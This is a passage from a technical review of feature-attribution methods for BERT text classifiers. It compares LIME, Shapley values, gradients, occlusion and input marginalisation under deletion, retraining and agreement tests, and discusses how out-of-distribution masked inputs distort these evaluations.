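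Lu and Ma found a similar order on 89 short newsgroup posts. Comprehensiveness was 0.89 for Shapley values, 0.69 for LIME, 0.44 for raw attention weights, 0.27 for gradient times input, 0.22 for integrated gradients and 0.13 for attention rollout. Lu and Ma also asked GPT-4, which had no access to the classifier, to pick the words that best supported the label. Its choices scored 0.58, higher than every gradient and attention method. A fairly good deletion score is therefore possible without any information about the model, presumably because a good classifier often relies on the words that a competent reader would choose.

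DecompX, the method that carries each token's share forward through the network, did better still in Edin and colleagues' tests. On longer Yelp reviews, its normalised comprehensiveness ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across six BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The ranges were 0.16 to 0.56 for LIME, 0.12 to 0.57 for integrated gradients, and 0.17 to 0.43 for attention weights from the last layer.

Deletion tests favor some methods over others. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the slower version of SLALOM fit their scores to the classifier's outputs for texts with missing words, and a deletion test measures the classifier's outputs for more such texts. DecompX isn't fitted to such texts, so its lead over LIME is stronger evidence of faithfulness than LIME's lead over gradients.

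A method can also search directly for the words that give the best score. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared LIME with a search that tried random sets of words and kept the best one. With at most about 1,000 runs of BERT per explanation, the random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A search that improved each set step by step did better than both.

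The winning sets show that words can score well without faithfully explaining a prediction. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about the results of medical trials, the best search had a sufficiency of −20.8 percentage points, meaning that BERT was on average about 21 points more confident when given only the selected part of the abstract than when given all of it. The selected words are sufficient for the label, but they can hardly explain why BERT was less confident about the full text.

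Manna and Sett tried a test that does not remove words. They altered texts slightly, for example by swapping in near-synonyms, until the classifier changed its label. They argued that a faithful method should then rank the words differently, and measured the difference as

$$d=\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the rank correlation between the explanations before and after the change. On SST-2 with synonym swaps, LIME scored 0.74 and the plain gradient only 0.17. Gradient times input, one of the weakest methods by comprehensiveness, scored 0.66.

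However, two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on this measure. LIME's 0.74 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5, so its ranking tended to reverse. This could happen because LIME explains whichever label the model predicts, and evidence for the old label counts against the new one. A method with unsigned scores cannot show this reversal, even if it identifies the right words before and after the change. The test may therefore reward signed scores more than faithfulness.

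### What a classifier does with missing words

Deletion tests and model-agnostic methods both depend on how a classifier responds to texts with gaps. These texts are out-of-distribution inputs, and the classifier can respond oddly to them. In an example from Crothers and colleagues, a classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with [UNK] lowered this to 72%, but removing more words raised it again, to 95% when only "words" was left. AOPC averages over all these steps, including later ones where the text has almost no content.

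Crothers and colleagues also compared the average hidden vectors of masked and unmasked texts and found that masking moved the vectors away from those of the training texts. Masking two important words was enough to move the vector of a short review far away. The shift differed between BERT and RoBERTa, which may help explain why models with similar accuracy got such different scores.

If removing a word changes the output, that is a fact about the model, whether or not the text was familiar. Hase and colleagues accept this, but they object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. Suppose a BERT classifier learns sentiment from a dictionary of single words, and an explanation then replaces a word with [MASK]. The score compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for [MASK], which never occurred in fine-tuning. The output for [MASK]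 depends largely on BERT's starting weights and training settings, so the score partly reflects something the model did not learn from the training data.

They then tested five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with [MASK], setting their vectors to zero, hiding them from the attention layers, and averaging over replacements suggested by a language model. With each method, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least with [MASK] or hidden tokens. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 percentage points worse than [MASK] for BERT, and suggested replacements were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

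Hase and colleagues take higher accuracy as a sign that a text is more familiar to the model. This is reasonable when comparing [MASK] with a zero vector, since neither adds words. It is less convincing when a language model suggests replacement words. If it fills the gap in "The acting is [MASK]" with "good" when the original word was "dull", the classifier may label the new sentence correctly and still be counted as wrong, because its answer is compared with the original label.

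### Replacements that BERT writes itself

Kim and colleagues proposed such replacements in 2020 under the name input marginalisation. They mask one word, use BERT to predict words for the gap, and average the classifier's output over those words, weighted by probability. The attribution is the difference between the original output and this average. Every input to the classifier is therefore a fairly natural sentence.

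Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a flaw in this method. BERT often suggests the original word. If it does so with probability $p$, and the classifier's average output for the other suggestions is $\bar f$, the difference in probability is

$$f(x)-\big[p\,f(x)+(1-p)\,\bar f\,\big]=(1-p)\,\big[f(x)-\bar f\,\big]$$

In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT predicted "stepping" with a probability of 0.98. Even if replacing it with any other word lowered the classifier's output from 0.8 to 0.3, the difference would be only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Input marginalisation converts the two outputs to log odds before subtracting them, but the score is still close to zero. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's output layer three times, and the score for "stepping" stayed near zero each time.

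BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% of the time in film reviews, 60% in sentence pairs and 65% in a reading-comprehension dataset. For the words it guessed correctly, the score mainly shows how predictable the word is, regardless of how the classifier uses it.

Kim and colleagues had nevertheless reported that their method did better than occlusion. Pham and colleagues traced this result to the test. They repeatedly removed the highest-scored words and measured the area under the curve of the output, so lower scores are better. In one version they deleted the words, and in the other they replaced them with BERT's first suggestion:

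| Method | SST-2, words deleted | SST-2, words replaced | Sentence pairs, words deleted | Sentence pairs, words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalisation | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Occlusion with [UNK] | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Occlusion with padding | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Occlusion by deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Occlusion by deletion was the best method when the test deleted words, and input marginalisation was the best when the test replaced them. In both cases, the best method removed words in the same way as the test. Comparisons that use [MASK] or padding both to compute attributions and to test them may have the same bias.

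The problem of unfamiliar texts also grows with the number of missing words. Deleting a single word, as occlusion does, lowered BERT's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points on the three datasets, while LIME's samples, which are missing about half their words, lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the missing words carried information. Still, natural replacements can help occlusion much less than they can help LIME. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's samples, LIME did slightly but consistently better on tests that retrained the classifier, although its highlights agreed no better with human annotations.

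### Retraining the classifier or preparing it for gaps

Retraining avoids testing a classifier on texts unlike its training data. In remove and retrain (ROAR), researchers delete the highest-scored words from every training and test text, train a new classifier on what remains, and measure its accuracy. If the deleted words mattered, the new classifier should do badly. Pham and colleagues used ROAR on SST-2, where BERT's original accuracy was 92.6%. After they deleted 10% of the words and retrained, accuracy was 74.6% with occlusion, 76.2% with input marginalisation and 89.2% with random deletion. At 20% and 30%, occlusion and input marginalisation no longer differed significantly.

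But ROAR tests a new classifier rather than the one that needs explaining. Suppose the original relied only on "superb", and training texts with "superb" usually also contain "brilliant". With "superb" deleted, a new classifier can learn to use "brilliant" and still be accurate, so a correct explanation of the original would fail the test. ROAR measures whether the deleted words held information that the rest of the text lacked. It also evaluates explanations across a whole dataset, so it cannot assess a single one.

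Hase and colleagues instead train the classifier on incomplete texts before explaining it. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared.

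Comprehensiveness usually fell as well. For LIME, it dropped from 52 to 36 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 34 to 22 on fact-checking. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made high scores easier to get. But the model itself may have changed, since a classifier trained to give the right label with most of the words missing learns to use whatever evidence is left, and so may depend less on any one word. Either explanation is consistent with the lower scores.

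Madsen and colleagues developed a similar idea in 2024 and tested it on 16 datasets. They masked random tokens during fine-tuning, so that the model was trained on texts with any share of their tokens masked. Attribution methods that use masking became consistently more faithful by the study's measure. This suggests that some of the errors blamed on these methods occur because the classifier was not fine-tuned on masked text. Training on masked text makes sense for a developer who is building a new classifier and wants to explain it later, but it cannot help explain a classifier already in use.

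Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the classifier unchanged and remove words only partly. They set randomly chosen entries in each word's vector to zero. Words with higher scores lose a larger share of their entries when measuring comprehensiveness and a smaller share when measuring sufficiency. This takes the size of each score into account, whereas removing the top five words treats all five alike.

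Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and ordinary versions by counting how often each measure gave a better result to a real attribution method than to random scores. Ordinary comprehensiveness did so in 39% of cases and the soft version in 53%, while the figures for sufficiency were 35% and 46%. These figures are low for a test of whether a measure can detect random scores, since tossing a coin would average 50%. However, the measures treat any rise in probability as zero, which can produce ties, and ties count as failures. The attribution methods may also be partly responsible for the low figures, as all five were gradient or attention methods or close relatives. A vector with half its entries set to zero also doesn't correspond to any real word, so it is unclear how much more familiar the soft versions make the input.

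### LIME-LLM and its gain of up to 135%

A large language model can generate more varied replacements for masked words than BERT. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear fit but uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate the replacements. It uses only 20 new texts per explanation, half with replacements that should preserve the label and half with replacements that should change it. Unmasked words stay unchanged.

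Mihaila and colleagues report that this beats ordinary LIME by 34% to 135% in ROC-AUC on BERT classifiers. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen word from the right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other word, so random scores average 0.5. Their right answer consists of the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. The gain therefore shows that the highlights are more plausible, and it is not evidence of faithfulness, although the paper uses that word for it. The test covered 150 texts, 50 from each dataset, all of which BERT had labelled correctly:

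| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's largest percentage gains come from the two datasets on which ordinary LIME did much worse than random scores. Mihaila and colleagues say LIME failed on CoLA, the grammar dataset, because broken sentences provide no signal. But without a signal, LIME should have scored about 0.5. Its score of 0.255 means that it systematically ranked the annotators' words low. Reversing the sign of every LIME score would turn 0.255 into 0.745 and 0.336 into 0.664, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. The signs would be reversed if, for example, LIME had explained the wrong label. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but the comparison with SHAP, where the gains are 10% to 29%, is probably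 a better guide.

The language model's choice of which words to mask may also bias the explanation. To change the label, LIME-LLM favors masking words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Because the highlights depend partly on this choice, they could match human annotations even if the classifier uses other words. Similarly, Lu and Ma found that GPT-4 could rank words fairly well without access to the classifier. Testing LIME-LLM on a classifier with a planted shortcut would show whether it can find a word that neither people nor language models would pick.

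### How closely methods agree

Comparing methods' scores directly avoids the risk that deletion tests favour some methods over others. In 2022, Neely and colleagues compared attention weights and several newer attribution methods on a transformer classifier and found that no two correlated strongly. They argued that researchers should therefore stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, the test Jain and Wallace had used in the dispute over recurrent networks.

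A low correlation can exaggerate how much two attribution methods disagree. Kendall's rank correlation, a common choice, is based on whether the methods put each pair of words in the same order. A 20-word review has 190 pairs. If only two words matter, 153 of these pairs consist of two unimportant words, whose order may be little more than noise. Two methods could rank both important words at the top in the same order, order the rest at random, and still have an average correlation of only 0.19 (37/190).

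Comparing only the highest-scored words avoids this but can exaggerate agreement. In Lu and Ma's experiments, Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their four highest-ranked words with GPT-4 on SST-2 and on a set of spoken commands. They call this overlap significant, but the texts averaged only about 7.4 words for BERT, so two random choices of four words would overlap by about 54%.

Explanations from the same method can also disagree between models. In 2021, Zafar and colleagues trained text classifiers from different random starting weights. According to Crothers and colleagues, Zafar's team found that two such models could make nearly the same predictions and still get different explanations. Some explanations also stayed the same when the model's trained weights were replaced with random ones. This is a more serious problem because an explanation that does not depend on what the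 model has learned cannot be faithful to it.

When white-box attribution scores differ between two nearly equivalent models, they may reflect a real difference in how the models work. LIME and Shapley values use only the models' outputs, but their scores can differ too. The models agree on ordinary reviews, but these methods also run them on reviews with many of the words removed, where the random starting weights can affect the outputs much more.

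### Local approximations over different texts

In 2022, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju offered a general explanation for such disagreements. They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all fit a simple linear model to the classifier near the input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the fit's error. For example, gradients use tiny changes to the word vectors, while Kernel SHAP uses texts with any number of words missing. The explanation does not cover raw attention weights.

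The classifier for "not bad" makes the consequences easy to see. Fitting a linear model to different selections of its four outputs (0 for the empty text, −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +1 for both) gives different scores:

| Texts in the neighbourhood | "not" | "bad" | Constant | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full text and the two single words | 3 | 2 | −4 | gives −4 for the empty text instead of 0 |
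| The empty text and the two single words | −1 | −2 | 0 | gives −3 for the full text instead of +1 |
| All four, with equal weights | 1 | 0 | −1 | wrong by 1 for every text |

The first row gives the occlusion scores, and the word scores in the third row equal the Shapley values. The score for "not" changes sign between rows, although every row is measured correctly. The first row shows the effect of removing a single word from the phrase, and the second shows the effect of adding a single word to an empty text.

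Han and colleagues also proved that no method can give the best approximation in every neighbourhood, so they recommend choosing a method for the neighbourhood that matters to the user. If the user wants to know whether a review would keep its label without the director's name, that neighbourhood contains only one text, and occlusion gives the exact answer. If a classifier were additive over all these texts, all three rows would agree, so disagreement between correctly computed fits can be a sign of interactions.

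### An impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) studied whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the model behaves near the input, for example whether slightly increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. If the set of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, users of such methods can do no better than random guessing on these questions.

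A model with a single input $z$ shows how this can happen. Take a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, and compare

$$F_1(z)=z,\qquad F_2(z)=3z-2z^2$$

Both functions return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But their slopes at the input are +1 and −1, so we can't tell from the score whether increasing $z$ slightly would raise or lower the output.

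The same can happen when whole words are removed. Removing one of the words "superb" and "brilliant" affected the three classifiers differently, even though the words had the same Shapley values in all three.

The theorem shows that the inference fails for some models, but not how often trained BERT classifiers are among them. It also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as plain gradients, which do measure slopes, and occlusion, which does measure the effect of removing one word. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first decide exactly what they want to know, and that it may then be simpler to query the model directly. A user who suspects that a review got its label because of the name "Eastwood" would replace the name with several others and record the log odds.

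### When one of two methods is wrong

Two methods can disagree because they measure different things. Input marginalisation gives "stepping" a score near zero because the word is easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, while occlusion may give it a high score because the classifier depends on it. Both scores can be correct, so the near-zero score is not evidence that the classifier doesn't use the word.

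In other cases, methods disagree because one of them is wrong. When gradient times input gives a planted token a large score with the wrong sign, that score is wrong for any reasonable question about the classifier. The amount of disagreement doesn't show whether a method is wrong or the methods address different questions. To find out, a user has to turn each score into a prediction, such as "without this word, the log odds will fall by 3", and check it against the model. This test doesn't work for scores that can't be turned into a checkable prediction, such as raw attention weights.

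Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness, particularly when the methods share a procedure. LIME and Kernel SHAP both query BERT with incomplete texts, so if BERT responds oddly to [MASK], both sets of attributions can be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between LIME and a gradient method is more informative because they are less likely to make the same error. Even then, both could be giving the same average effect for each word, which doesn't show whether the classifier adds the words' effects or responds only when the words appear together.
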